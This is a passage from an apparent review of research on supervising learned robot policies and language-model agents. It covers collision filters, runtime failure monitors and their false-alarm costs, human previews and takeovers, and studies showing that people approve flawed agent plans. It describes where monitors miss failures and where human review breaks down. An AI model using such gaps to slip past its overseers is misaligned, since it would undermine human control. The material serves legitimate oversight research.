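| Task | Start of correction before closest approach, with lookahead | Start of correction, distance only |
|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle on a shelf | 2.12 s | 0.11 s |
| Pouring | 1.11 s | 0.12 s |
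| Laying down a plate | 0.86 s | 0.12 s |

No run ended in a collision. The earlier corrections also made the movement smoother, cutting jerk to about a third on the bottle task and a quarter on the pouring task, but hardly reducing it on the plate task. Vats and colleagues report one figure per task with no measure of spread, so it is unclear how much these times vary. A warning of 0.9 to 2.1 seconds could give an attentive person enough time to press a stop button, while 0.1 seconds is too short.

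The method also steered the arm around a ball that a person moved into its path by hand. The program recalculated V a hundred times a second using the ball's latest position but did not predict where the ball would go next, so the proof covers only a fixed obstacle. Path-consistent braking, by contrast, allows for every movement a person could make within the speed limit.

### Commitment or lookahead

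These experiments support lookahead more than commitment. Thumm and Althoff obtained the safety guarantee with a policy that set only one goal position at a time and could replace it several times a second. A new goal took effect only after the program had checked the new motion and the stop that would follow it. The arm therefore had a stopping motion to fall back on when the goal changed, and the policy did not have to commit to a sequence.

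Success rose from 0.44 to 0.72 when the filter received the policy's actions together instead of one by one, which shows that giving a filter several upcoming waypoints helps. That was the only difference between the two versions. In both, the policy output a sequence and the arm worked through its actions, so the rise does not show a benefit of commitment either.

Sequences are still a convenient source of that knowledge. Vats and colleagues could calculate their policies' future movements because each velocity depended only on the robot's own position. To do the same for a VLA, a program would first have to predict the future camera images. A policy that outputs sixteen actions at once provides its next waypoints without that prediction.

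A direct test of commitment would keep the filter and the sixteen-action predictions the same and vary only how many actions the arm executes before it queries the policy again. Römer and colleagues did not run that comparison. If the arm did just as well when it replanned after every action, a filter could use the policy's predictions without making the arm ignore new camera images, even for 0.2 seconds.

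## Robot experiments on failure alarms and whether acting on them helps

Runtime monitors are meant to detect failures that a collision filter misses, such as a gripper repeatedly closing on nothing. They lack the proofs that support the collision checks, but they can detect a wider range of problems. Several depend on action sequences, comparing a planned movement with the next plan, the scene in front of the robot, or plans that worked in the past.

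### Comparing one sequence with the next

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha et al., 2024) presents Sentinel, which compares the actions that two successive sequences plan for the same time steps. If a policy outputs sixteen actions and the robot executes eight before replanning, the last eight actions of the old sequence cover the same time steps as the first eight of the new one. A policy that is working should plan similar movements for those steps both times, while a failing one may keep switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right.

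Two sequences can also differ for harmless reasons, because these policies choose partly at random and there may be two good routes. Sentinel therefore draws many sequences at each query and measures the statistical distance between the old and new sets over the steps they share. It adds up these distances during the run and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. Agia and colleagues collected 50 successful runs per simulated task, or ten for the real robot, and set the threshold at the value that 95% of the totals stayed below. This keeps the false-alarm rate to about 5% on new runs under similar conditions, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on missed failures.

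A second detector checks whether the robot is making progress. It uses a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images and video. The model receives the video so far, a task description and the time limit, and judges whether the robot is failing. This detector is meant to catch robots that stall or confidently put an object in the wrong place.

In a simulated task in which two robots close a box, the overlap alarm caught 99% of failures, with a false-alarm rate of 6%. In tests where the policy mostly failed in a consistent way, the overlap alarm caught only 44% of failures, while both detectors together caught 93%. On a real robot pushing a chair, the overlap alarm caught eight of ten failed runs and both detectors together caught all ten, in each case with one false alarm in ten successful runs.

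These alarms come late for preventing accidents. In the failed chair runs they came after 9.6 seconds on average, and the language model needed about 14 seconds to answer a query. Agia (2026) says in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* that the method detects failures as they occur and does not aim to predict them. The researchers applied the detectors to recorded runs, so no alarm stopped a robot.

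Executing more actions per query can help the overlap alarm catch failures, but the alarm cannot work if the robot executes the whole sequence. On the task of pushing a T-shaped block, it caught 61% of failures when the robot executed two actions per query, 78% with four and 95% with eight. Agia and colleagues think that too little changes in two steps for the plans to diverge. The alarm compares the policy's earlier and later predictions for the same time steps, so the robot must leave part of each sequence unexecuted.

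### Later alarms

A weakness of the running total is that it can only grow, so a long run may set off the alarm merely because it is long, and failed runs tend to be long. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, found that totals work much better on tasks where failed runs last far longer than successful ones. They tested Sentinel's overlap alarm on three simulated tasks and two real ones. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone) was 0.68, where guessing would give 0.5, and ranged from 0.48 on sorting blocks to 0.88 on pushing a chair.

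Their own monitor, FIPER, uses only recent steps and raises an alarm when both the camera images are unfamiliar to the policy and repeated samples of the next sequence scatter widely instead of clustering around a few options. Its balanced accuracy was 0.78, and its alarms came on average 30% of the way through the longest permitted run, compared with 42% for the overlap alarm. It caught about nine in ten failures but also interrupted 35% of the successful runs.

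Monitors for VLAs have to work with much larger networks. *SAFE* (2025) trains a detector on a VLA's internal activations from both successful and failed runs, and applies it to tasks absent from the detector's training data. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) does not require recorded failures. Its first alarm measures how far the activations lie from those on the training data. Its second is a version of the overlap check that takes less computation. It compares a single old sequence with a single new one and divides the difference by the amount of planned movement, so a disagreement of a centimetre counts for more during a slow, precise motion than during a fast one.

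Seligmann and colleagues tested both alarms with two VLAs on six real tasks, with about 80 runs of each policy. Their version of Sentinel's check sampled 32 sequences per query, which was too slow to run live, so they computed it afterwards from recordings. The single-sequence check did better on most of the tasks. When one VLA stacked blocks, for example, the single-sequence check scored 0.92 and Sentinel's scored 0.35, on a scale where 1 is perfect. With the other VLA, the scores were much closer, at 0.95 and 0.84. Running both new alarms added only one to three milliseconds to each query.

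The check that uses less compute smooths its score heavily because a single disagreement is weak evidence. Each new comparison contributes a tenth of the score, and the previous score contributes the rest. If a policy suddenly becomes erratic, the score takes seven queries to get halfway to its new level, or 3.5 seconds at two queries a second. The alarm based on activations needs no smoothing and tends to come earlier, but it is less accurate. Seligmann and colleagues warn that their system can miss a policy that confidently stops or ignores its instructions, and that nobody should rely on it alone for safety around people.

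### Watching the space the robot is about to enter

A planned sequence also shows which parts of the scene matter. *PATCH* (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) converts the active sequence into a path for the gripper and draws that path as a broad corridor on the image from an overhead camera. A learned model predicts how each patch of the image should change if nothing disturbs the robot. The monitor ignores changes that the arm causes and raises an alarm when an unexplained change persists inside the corridor.

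Zhou and colleagues tested this on 400 short recordings of two real arms, one folding a towel and the other placing a cup on a rack. The table gives the share of recordings in which PATCH and a version of FIPER raised an alarm.

| Event | Alarm wanted | PATCH | FIPER version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed run | no | 5% | 3% |
| Lasting change away from the path | no | 4% | 26% |
| Brief obstruction in the path | no | 7% | 39% |
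| Lasting obstruction in the path | yes | 97% | 86% |

The planned path accounts for only part of this result. A simpler monitor that looked for changes anywhere in the image raised false alarms in 12% of the recordings with a lasting change elsewhere, and adding the corridor cut this to 4%. For brief obstructions, adding the corridor alone reduced false alarms only from 97% to 91%. Most of the improvement for brief obstructions came from predicting normal motion and waiting to see whether the change lasted.

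The researchers also let the alarms control the robot. When PATCH raised an alarm, the arm paused and kept its grip while a second arm or other help dealt with the problem. The original policy resumed once the corridor was clear. With PATCH, the robot completed 17 of 20 disturbed runs. With the FIPER version in the same setup, it completed six, mainly because that monitor often failed to detect that the obstruction had gone. With a vision-language model, which took 2.85 seconds to answer, it completed three. Pausing and resuming therefore worked when the monitor could also detect that the problem was over. The comparison did not include a robot without a monitor.

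The brief obstructions in the third row included a person's hand that entered the work area and withdrew, and Zhou and colleagues counted an alarm in that case as an error. Tuning a monitor to ignore such a hand can reduce interruptions, but the robot still needs a separate safeguard against hitting the person.

*ActFovea* (2026) extends the comparison to the robot's sensors. It checks whether the camera view, the robot's measured movement and the proposed actions are consistent with the same physical events, to detect delayed or frozen images as well as action sequences that drift.

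### Handing control to an operator and taking it back

A policy can also keep producing smooth sequences that agree with each other but no longer fit the scene. For instance, if somebody moves a box five centimetres, the arm may reach for the place where the lid used to be. A consistency check may miss this, as the 44% result for Sentinel suggests. *AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) addresses this by comparing the current view and the proposed actions with successful past runs.

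The system stores the camera view at each moment of those runs, along with the forty actions that followed. While the policy is in control, the monitor works as follows, five times a second:

1. It finds up to sixteen stored moments that look most like the current view, and requires all three cameras to match.
2. From these it picks the three whose recorded actions are closest to the first forty actions of the new sequence.
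3. It computes one score for how similar the views are and another for how much the actions differ, using whichever of the robot's two arms matches worse.
4. If either score falls outside its limit twice in a row, the operator gets control.

The search covers only stretches of the past runs, and these stretches move forward as the task proceeds. A robot that keeps repeating a failed grasp eventually runs out of matching moments, which also triggers a handover. In ten runs with a lowered object, the monitor caught every such failure. When Tang and Zhi stopped the stretches from moving forward, it caught three in ten.

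Returning control to the policy requires passing a separate test with stricter limits. While the operator works, the policy keeps proposing sequences in the background, and the monitor compares them with every stored moment because the operator may have finished part of the task. Tang and Zhi set both pairs of limits using six expert demonstrations that the policy had not trained on. Each limit for taking control away would fail the worst 5% of the scores from those demonstrations, and each limit for returning it would fail the worst 30%. This gap stops control from switching back and forth.

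In a controlled test of opening a box, the monitor handed control to the operator in all ten runs with a shifted box, returned it correctly each time, and never interrupted ten normal runs. Two earlier methods interrupted 80 to 90% of the normal runs. With only ten normal runs, the monitor's true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 26%. A handover also counted as correct if it came up to three seconds after the missed grasp, so the operator did not have to prevent the failure.

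In this test, the monitor detected the failure from the camera view and used the planned actions mainly to determine when the policy could resume control. Removing the score that compares views made the monitor miss all ten shifted boxes. When only the score that compares actions was removed, it still caught nine, but it returned control correctly in only 56% of cases.

Tang and Zhi used the operator's corrections as new training data. The success rates below come from 25 unassisted runs per task, after two rounds of correction and retraining for the first seven tasks and three rounds for the last two. In the manual version, the operator decided when to take over and when to hand back. The last column gives the operator's total time in control.

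| Task | Before | Manual handover | Automatic handover | Ten more full demonstrations | Operator time, manual / automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking apart a pegged object | 16% | 56% | 72% | 60% | 287 s / 127 s |
| Passing a wooden potato between hands | 44% | 80% | 76% | 64% | 74 s / 50 s |
| Folding a towel | 56% | 100% | 96% | 68% | 145 s / 140 s |
| Packing a towel in a bag | 24% | 36% | 60% | 40% | 267 s / 171 s |
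| Packing a box with a lid | 8% | 92% | 100% | 60% | 247 s / 130 s |
| Sorting wooden plants | 24% | 56% | 72% | 32% | 157 s / 129 s |
| Packing a towel in a box | 44% | 60% | 84% | 68% | 83 s / 112 s |
| Packing two towels in a box | 28% | – | 88% | 52% | – |
| Bagging towels and a cable | 8% | – | 48% | 28% | – |

On the first seven tasks, average success rose from 31% to 69% with manual handovers and to 80% with automatic ones. Automatic handovers also cut operator time from 180 to 123 seconds per task, about a quarter of the time that ten extra demonstrations took. These results are good evidence that the alarms came at useful moments for teaching. They are weaker evidence about supervision, because the success rates measure the policy after training and the times cover only successful runs. Tang and Zhi do not report how often the robot and operator together finished a task that the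 robot alone would have failed.

### Whether a failing run can still be saved

Measuring that requires knowing what would have happened without the alarm. Unlike a real robot, a simulated one can return to an earlier moment and try again. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,562 runs by two VLAs on simulated tabletop tasks, saving the complete state of the robot and policy between sequences, every eight or ten steps. They restored these states to run 128,340 alternative continuations. In 3,000 checks, a restored run reproduced the original movement exactly.

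From each point, the policy either continued directly or resumed after a scripted recovery. In the recovery, the arm froze for eight steps, lowered and released whatever it was holding, drew back, and paused. Small random disturbances to the arm's actions made the continuations differ. A point counted as recoverable if the chance of success within the time left, by a deliberately cautious estimate, was at least 50%.

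In the main test of one VLA, 66 runs failed. Only 14 of them had a recoverable point if the policy continued, and the last such point typically came at step 44 of 220. With the scripted recovery also available, 34 had a recoverable point, and the last one typically came at step 64. The other 32 had none under either response. Whether a run could be rescued therefore depended on what the supervisor could do, and any chance of rescue usually ended in the first third of the run.

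The recovery script did not always help. With the other VLA, 25 of 55 failures were recoverable with each response on its own. With two deliberately weakened versions of the first VLA, the script reduced the number of recoverable failures from 50 to 43 out of 51, and from 51 to 41 out of 87. Responding earlier was not always better either. In a closer study of 20 failures, eight had stretches where the script worked less well than it did later in the same run.

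These counts also depend on the time limit. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues reset the second VLA's time limit after each restart, 29 of its 55 failures changed category in a preliminary analysis. A supervisor who can give the robot more time may be able to save runs counted as lost in this test.

### How many false alarms a monitor can afford

Stopping a failing run early saves time even when the run cannot be rescued. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues compared this saving with the cost of false alarms for the simplest response, which is to stop, reset the scene and start again. They assigned each reset a cost of 1 and set the cost per step so that a typical successful run totals 0.1.

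Let p be the share of runs that fail, d the share of those that the monitor catches, and c the cost of a step. If an alarm ends a failing run S steps early, it saves c × S. The reset does not count against it, because a failed run needs one anyway. A false alarm is different. It forces a reset, which costs 1, and a new attempt, which costs C on average, counting any further retries. It also cuts R steps from a run that would have succeeded, so its net cost is 1 + C − c × R. Over many runs, the savings equal the losses when

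p × d × c × S = (1 − p) × f × (1 + C − c × R)

Solving for f gives the break-even false-alarm rate:

f* = p/(1 − p) × d × c × S / (1 + C − c × R)

One of the monitors raised an alarm when the gripper had barely moved for some time. In the main test, p was 0.137, d was 0.879, c was 0.1/97, S was 87, C was 0.297 and R was 54. Out of 1,000 runs, about 137 would fail and the monitor would catch 121 of them. Each catch would save 0.09 resets, for a total of 10.8. Each false alarm adds 1.24 resets, so the savings would offset fewer than nine false alarms among the 863 successful runs, a rate of 1.0%. The monitor's actual rate was 7.25%, or about 63 false alarms. Acting on its alarms added an average of 0.08 resets per completed task, an increase of 28%.

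An ideal detector that recognised every failure at the first step would save 220 steps per failure. Even then, false alarms would cancel the savings if their rate exceeded 2.8 to 3.3% with this VLA, or 2.0 to 2.4% with the other, depending on when they occurred. FIPER's 35% on its own tasks is far above these limits, and the 5% target that Agia and colleagues used for Sentinel is also above them, although resets and failures on those tasks may have quite different consequences.

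Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues then asked whether the usual tests of monitors would have revealed the problem. They applied five common measures of detection and timing to each of 15 combinations of monitor and test condition. The monitors passed 61 of these 75 tests, but none of the 15 combinations was shown to cost less than never intervening. Many of the tests overlap, so the two counts describe a pattern rather than independent results.

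The length of failed runs is again part of the explanation. Every failure in the study was a run that reached the time limit, so a score that just counted elapsed sequences separated failures from successes perfectly. The comparison covered monitors based on stalling, jerky commands, disagreement between sampled actions, and internal activations in the style of *SAFE*. It did not include the overlap alarms of Sentinel and VLA-FAIL, which might do better but would have to meet the same limit on false alarms.

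### How far the result depends on the costs

The limit is low largely because a reset counts as much as ten successful runs. At that weight, stopping a failure can save at most 0.23 resets, while a false alarm usually adds more than one. Giving resets less weight narrows the gap but did not reverse the result in the main test. When a reset counted only as much as two successful runs, the stalling monitor still added 0.055 resets to each completed task.

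A monitor is more useful when the policy fails often, because there are more bad runs to stop and fewer good ones to spoil. With the weakened policies, the activation-based monitor lowered costs in three of six tests, and the largest reduction came where 34% of runs failed. Responding to alarms with the scripted recovery, which is gentler than a reset, cut the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but no monitor clearly beat doing nothing in the two main conditions. When the researchers chose alarm thresholds to minimise cost, five of eight settings produced no alarms on new runs.

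The model leaves out injury and damage, since every failure was only a waste of time. The formula can be extended to include them. Let L be the average harm per failure, measured in resets, and let s be the share of that harm that an alarm prevents when it catches a failure. A caught failure now saves c × S + s × L. Every new attempt also carries some risk, which adds L × p/(1 − p) to C. The break-even rate becomes

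f* = p/(1 − p) × d × (c × S + s × L) / (1 + C + L × p/(1 − p) − c × R)

Suppose one failure in a thousand injures someone, and the designer considers an injury as bad as a thousand resets, so L is 1. With the stalling monitor's other values unchanged, the highest acceptable false-alarm rate rises from 1.0% to 10.9% if its alarms always come in time to prevent the harm. The monitor's actual rate of 7.25% is below that limit. If only half the alarms come in time, the limit is 5.9%, and acting on them is again not worthwhile. If they all come too late, the limit is about 0.9%.

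Most people would weigh an injury far more heavily than a thousand resets. As L grows, the limit approaches d × s, the share of harm that the monitor prevents. It stays below 100% because each false alarm leads to another attempt in which someone could get hurt. This assumes that the robot has to finish the job. If a supervisor can abandon the task, or send people away from the table before the next attempt, false alarms do less harm and a more sensitive monitor makes sense. Where failures could endanger people, Römer and colleagues suggest making FIPER more sensitive by raising an alarm when either of its two signals is high. In their tests, one version of this setting caught 93% of failures and raised alarms earlier, but it also interrupted 57% of successful runs.

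The timing of the alarm therefore matters more when people are at risk. The stalling monitor raised its alarms at step 133 on average, long after the typical last chance to recover.

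## Experiments with people who see the plan before it runs

An alarm that reacts to what a robot has already done often comes too late to save the run. Someone who sees the next movement before it begins might step in sooner, but only if people can tell a bad movement from a good one by looking at a drawing of it. Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2017), in *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays*, tested this ability in 32 volunteers, using an industrial robot called Baxter.

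### Spotting a collision in a planned movement

Baxter's arm could take 14 different paths between two fixed points above a table covered in blocks. The blocks partly hid one another, so no single viewpoint showed them all. For each path, the volunteers had to judge whether the arm would hit a block. They did this with three interfaces:

- **Watching.** The arm moved, and the volunteer pressed a button to stop it if a collision seemed about to happen.
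- **Monitor.** The arm stood still while a screen showed its whole path as a series of blue arms, darker for later positions, over a 3D scan of the table. The volunteer could turn the view with a mouse and keyboard.
- **Headset.** The arm stood still, and the same blue arms appeared over the real table. The volunteer could walk around them.

| | Watching | Monitor | Headset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
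| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.82 | 0.94 | 1.79 |
| Average time per judgement | – | 19.4 s | 12.0 s |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 | 37 | 42 | 35 |
| Felt able to predict collisions, from 1 to 7 | 4.1 | 3.4 | 5.3 |

Sensitivity (d′) measures how well people distinguish colliding paths from safe ones, regardless of how readily they say "collision". Someone who favors neither answer and has a d′ of 1.79 would catch about 81% of collisions and raise a false alarm on about 19% of safe paths. With a d′ of 0.82, the figures would be about 66% and 34%. People who favor one answer are less accurate at the same d′.

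The headset beat both other interfaces on accuracy and sensitivity. The monitor showed the complete path in advance but did not do significantly better than watching on either measure. Many volunteers found the virtual camera awkward to move, and on average they felt no better able to predict collisions with the monitor than by watching. A preview on an ordinary screen may therefore add little to a stop button, even when the plan it shows is complete and correct.

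Practice may explain some of the headset's advantage over watching with a stop button, because everyone did the watching test first and the same 14 paths came up with every interface. Practice cannot easily explain the headset's advantage over the monitor, because Rosen and colleagues alternated the order of those two.

Time is the larger obstacle to using this result for supervision. The volunteers needed 12 seconds per path with the headset, 38% less than with the monitor. (The paper reports 62% because it divides the saving by the shorter time.) A robot that queries its policy twice a second would produce 24 new sequences in that time. Half a second of movement is probably easier to judge than a long path through half-hidden blocks, but the experiment did not test such short movements, and the arm never moved while people judged a preview. Even with unlimited time and a fixed path, people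 using the best display got about one judgement in four wrong.

### A preview for someone working beside the robot

A preview can also help a person who does not intend to stop the robot. In *Mixed Reality as Communication Medium for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Macciò, Carfì and Mastrogiovanni (2022) had 12 people build a wooden chair with a Baxter robot, which fetched parts, handed over tools and put them away. Each person built the chair once with a headset and once without, and the researchers alternated which came first. The headset showed a translucent copy of the robot's arm making each movement three seconds before the real arm did.

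With the preview, people had significantly fewer collisions, counting those between the person and the robot and between the robot and objects on the table. At least half of the people finished without any. They also helped the robot significantly more often, for example by nudging a badly placed tool so that the gripper could pick it up. The job took about ten minutes with or without the preview. Macciò and colleagues think the preview saved no time because the robot followed a fixed script and the collisions delayed it by only seconds.

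In effect, the robot delayed each movement by three seconds and then performed it as shown. The delay did little harm here because the arm's job did not depend on anything that changed quickly. It gave people time to move themselves or the object, and they could do this without a stop button or a better plan for the robot. When a robot works near people, much of a preview's value may come from this kind of adjustment, which the original claim about early overrides does not cover.

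The study is small, and the headset was not the only difference between the sessions. Before the headset sessions, people lined up the real parts and tools with their virtual copies, whereas the researchers arranged everything for the sessions without it. Lining up the parts may have taught people where the robot would reach. A fairer comparison would have people wear the headset and do the same preparation in both sessions, with the moving hologram switched off in one.

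### Taking over a simulated car from a forecast

Two recent systems let people preview the policy's plan and take control. Both use these takeovers to train the policy, which affects what their results can show about supervision.

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, used a simulated car in heavy traffic and a simulated robot arm that wiped a board or placed a metal ring over a peg. The policy was reactive and had no sequence to display, so the software assumed that it would repeat its current action for ten steps and drew the resulting path as a row of dots. For the car, the dots turned red if the path ended in a collision. The display updated once a second, and the person could take over with a gamepad or keyboard.

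The forecast assumes that the current action continues, but the policy chooses a new action at every step. A car steering through a bend could appear to be heading off the road even though the policy would straighten the wheel in time. It could also appear safe just before the policy swerves. For real vehicles, Cai and colleagues suggest a simpler forecast that also assumes all other traffic stands still.

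When a person takes over, the algorithm records that they preferred their own action to the policy's, both in the current position and in the next few forecast positions. This trains the policy on dangerous positions it never reached. But a correction that suits the current position may not suit one several steps later. In the driving task, the policy learned fastest when the algorithm applied each correction to four future positions, and did worse when it applied them to more.

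Five university students with driving licences took part in the human experiment. After 10,000 steps of training, about 2,900 of them under human control, the car completed 76% of its test drives alone. The best of the earlier methods reached 46% with 4,900 steps of human control, and another reached 45% with 3,200 steps. A human driver completed 95%.

These figures do not isolate the effect of the forecast. In further tests, a trained network replaced the human and took over whenever the forecast contained a crash, a departure from the road or very slow driving. It followed this rule while training every method, so the forecast was the same for all of them, yet the new method still did much better. When Cai and colleagues kept the forecast-based takeovers but removed the preference training, the success rate fell from 81% to 42%. They did not test the preference training without the forecast.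 They say that the display spares people the strain of anticipating the car's behaviour, but they measured success and human control time, not mental workload.

### Taking over a real robot from its next thirty actions

Jiang and colleagues used a policy that outputs action sequences in a system called PHIL. The operator of a real robot arm wears a headset that shows the next thirty actions as two lines in the air, one for each gripper tip. The lines are darker for later actions, and the gap between them shows whether the gripper will be open or closed. The robot carries out ten of the actions before querying the policy again, so the operator has a little over a second's notice of a movement that may still change.

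The operator takes over by squeezing the trigger on a hand controller and moving the controller. While the operator is in control, the policy continues to output sequences, which the headset displays but the robot does not perform. When a displayed sequence looks right, the operator releases the trigger and the policy resumes control. The operator uses the preview to decide when to make both switches, whereas software made those decisions in AutoIntervene, the robot system with automatic handovers.

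In one task, the robot had to put a pot on a stove, place a carrot in it and close the lid. The operator took over when the displayed path did not approach the carrot, or went to the pot before the gripper had picked the carrot up. To recognise such a path as a mistake, the operator had to know the right order of the steps, which the display did not show.

PHIL then trains the policy on pairs of thirty-action sequences that start from the same position. One is a sequence the operator rejected by staying in control, and the other is the sequence the robot performed. Training makes the performed sequence more likely relative to the rejected one. Jiang and colleagues compared PHIL with HG-DAgger, an older method that trains the policy to imitate the operator's corrections. In the main comparison, operators collecting corrections for HG-DAgger watched the robot without a preview.

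The four real tasks were picking up a banana, folding a towel, cooking a carrot and putting a lemon in a drawer. For each task and each amount of initial training data, an operator corrected the robot in five runs, taking over as often as necessary. The retrained policy then made 25 attempts alone. With a diffusion policy, the average success rate was 30.0% before any corrections, 44.0% with HG-DAgger and 70.3% with PHIL. With a VLA, tested on three of the tasks, the corresponding averages were 31.6%, 57.8% and 76.9%.

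PHIL changed the preview and the training method at the same time. A further experiment separated their effects, using the diffusion policy in the setting with the least initial data. The table shows average success over the four tasks, with each figure based on 100 attempts. Without any corrections, the average was 16%. The mixed data came from two runs with a preview and three without.

| Training method | Corrections without preview | Corrections with preview | Mixed |
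|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the correction (HG-DAgger) | 37% | 40% | 52% |
| Prefer the correction to the rejected plan (PHIL) | 31% | 54% | 12% |

With ordinary imitation, the preview raised success by three points, which could easily be chance. The new training method did slightly worse than imitation when the operator had no preview, so most of the improvement appeared only when Jiang and colleagues combined the method with the preview. But imitation with mixed corrections did almost as well as the full system, while PHIL's method with the same mixture did worse than the policy had done before any correction. The value of corrections made with a preview therefore depends heavily on how the policy learns from them. Each task had only five correction runs of each kind, so one unusual run could have affected several of these figures.

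The clearest sign that the preview changed operators' behavior is the number of unnecessary recoveries the trained policies made, such as backing away to retry a grasp that had not failed. Policies that imitate people who correct mistakes late also learn the recovery movements, and sometimes perform them when nothing is wrong. Over 120 successful runs per condition, policies trained by imitation on corrections made without a preview performed 214 unnecessary recoveries, compared with 21 for those trained on corrections made with one. Corrections made up a similar share of the training data in both conditions. Operators with the preview seem to have stepped in before there was anything to recover from.

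This evidence is still indirect because the success rates measure how well retrained policies work alone, not how many accidents operators averted. Jiang and colleagues do not report how many operators took part, how often they took over or how many takeovers were unnecessary. To measure accidents averted, researchers could insert known errors into a robot's sequences, show the preview to only half of the operators, and count the timely, late and unnecessary takeovers in each group. The test would also show whether operators can keep watching the lines closely when errors are rare.

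### Explaining the policy before the drive

Another way to improve takeovers is to teach people in advance where a policy tends to fail. Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, consider an operator who can take over from a machine at any moment. Each takeover lasts a fixed number of steps and carries a penalty. The operator has to avoid leaving a flawed policy in control without taking over so often that the policy becomes useless. Menkes and colleagues argue that explaining every situation as it arises may be impractical when the operator has to decide immediately, so their explanation is a short selection of recorded runs shown beforehand.

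Software chooses the selection by estimating how much could be learned from it. For each candidate set of runs, it trains a simple model to predict the policy's action from the situation, then tests it on runs outside the set. The score is the average of log P(a | s), where P(a | s) is the probability the model gives to the policy's actual action a in situation s. A set that contains only driving on an empty road would score badly, because it reveals little about what the policy does in traffic. Because the software can't try every possible set, it repeatedly combines parts of good sets and keeps the best results.

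In one experiment, 160 people watched a simulated car on a four-lane highway. The car drove well in three lanes, but in the leftmost lane it only repeated one action, either speeding up or slowing down. Each person watched either a high-scoring or a low-scoring set of five runs. They then saw pairs of paused driving scenes and chose the one in each pair where they would take over. People who had seen the high-scoring set chose correctly more often (p = 0.02).

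The result suggests that well-chosen examples help people recognise where a policy needs help. Every group saw examples, so the experiment does not show how much people gain from watching any at all. Participants compared pairs of still scenes without time pressure, and only five of the ten pairs had a right answer. The stated aim was to optimise the number of takeovers, but nobody drove in this experiment, and it did not measure how often participants would have interfered while the car was doing well.

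In an earlier pilot, people who had watched a selection with crashes tended to link the policy with other scenes of crashes, and paid less attention to its speed or lane changes. This is a reason for caution about the scoring, because a computer model that learns from the examples would not necessarily share that bias. A selection that teaches the model well may still mislead a person.

This kind of explanation and a preview would help with different parts of the supervisor's job. A supervisor who knows that the car drives badly in the left lane can decide when to pay attention, but would need a preview to see what the car will do in the next second. The preview does not show whether the policy is usually reliable in such a place. The experiment did not combine the two.

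### Approving a plan written in words

Software agents built on large language models often offer a more convenient preview. Before booking a flight or changing a program, such an agent can write out its plan as numbered steps and wait. The reader does not have to interpret lines in the air or decide within a second.

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested whether people use this opportunity well. They analysed the results of 248 people, recruited online, who supervised an assistant on six simulated everyday tasks, including exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill, setting an alarm and planning a trip to Japan. The assistant used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is weak by current standards. Its initial plans were correct for three tasks and flawed for the other three.

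The researchers divided people into four groups of about sixty. One group only watched the assistant plan and act. Another could edit the plan before the assistant followed it automatically. A third had to accept the plan, but could approve, correct or replace each action as it came up. The last group could change both the plan and the actions. The table shows how often the final result was correct, over all six tasks and in three of them.

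| What people could change | All tasks | Currency | Alarm | Trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% | 0% | 95% | 6% |
| The plan | 47% | 10% | 75% | 3% |
| Each action | 53% | 0% | 89% | 23% |
| Both | 56% | 13% | 82% | 22% |

Involving people did not reliably improve the results. In the currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step, but the assistant could perform only one action per step. Splitting that step was the only way to succeed, but few people with editing tools managed it. In the alarm task, the plan was already right, and people who edited it made the result worse. Editing also lowered the average quality of the other two correct plans.

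He and colleagues also asked people whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome. They counted an answer as well calibrated if the person trusted a fully correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. Depending on the task and group, 75 to 97% of answers were well calibrated when the initial plan was correct, but only 3 to 27% were when it was flawed. On average, half of the answers were well calibrated, the same share as someone would have achieved by trusting all six original plans without reading them. Being able to edit plans did not improve calibration, nor did approving actions improve people's judgement of the results.

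Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and of the 124 who could correct actions, 114 did so. Being involved in both stages increased participants' mental workload. Editing the plan made people less confident in it, but that lower confidence did not help them pick out the flawed plans. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". The researchers suspect that the clear, logical layout made the plans persuasive even when they were wrong.

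A current model would probably make fewer mistakes in these tasks, which would improve the results. But people would not necessarily be better at finding the remaining mistakes, which might look just as plausible.

Other research is more favourable to human involvement. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites work in which people and agents did better together, although communication between them added steps in simulated conditions. In the currency and trip tasks, a person could also correct a run that the assistant could not complete correctly alone. The benefit seems to depend on whether the person notices the fault and has a tool to fix it.

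### Making a plan easier to question

Better tools might make people examine plans more carefully. *Cocoa* (2024) presents a system that lets a person and an agent share the steps of a plan in a document. Users completed 86 steps in a laboratory study. They edited 28 steps, reassigned 15 between themselves and the agent, added 12 and deleted 4. People will change a written plan when editing is easy, but given the results of the alarm task, the number of edits alone is a poor sign of good supervision.

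Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *Waypoint*, looked more closely at what people change and why. They began by interviewing ten software practitioners about the plans coding agents write before changing a program. Six said they skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or simply approved them. Five had approved plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to check the finished code. One had become so used to the agent's requests for confirmation that the response was "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

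The researchers then built a review tool that marks the assumptions and decisions in a plan. A developer can comment on a passage, reject an assumption, edit the text, or add a test that the finished program must pass. The agent revises the plan and shows what has changed. The tool treats assumptions as accepted unless the developer rejects them, so that developers don't face another series of prompts that they approve automatically.

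Sixteen regular users of coding agents, most of them working developers, each planned two new features for a bookmark manager they had never worked on. They used the new tool for one feature and the ordinary plan mode of a widely used coding agent (Claude Code or Codex) for the other. Felder and colleagues varied the order of the tools and of the features.

| | Ordinary plan mode | New tool |
|---|---|---|
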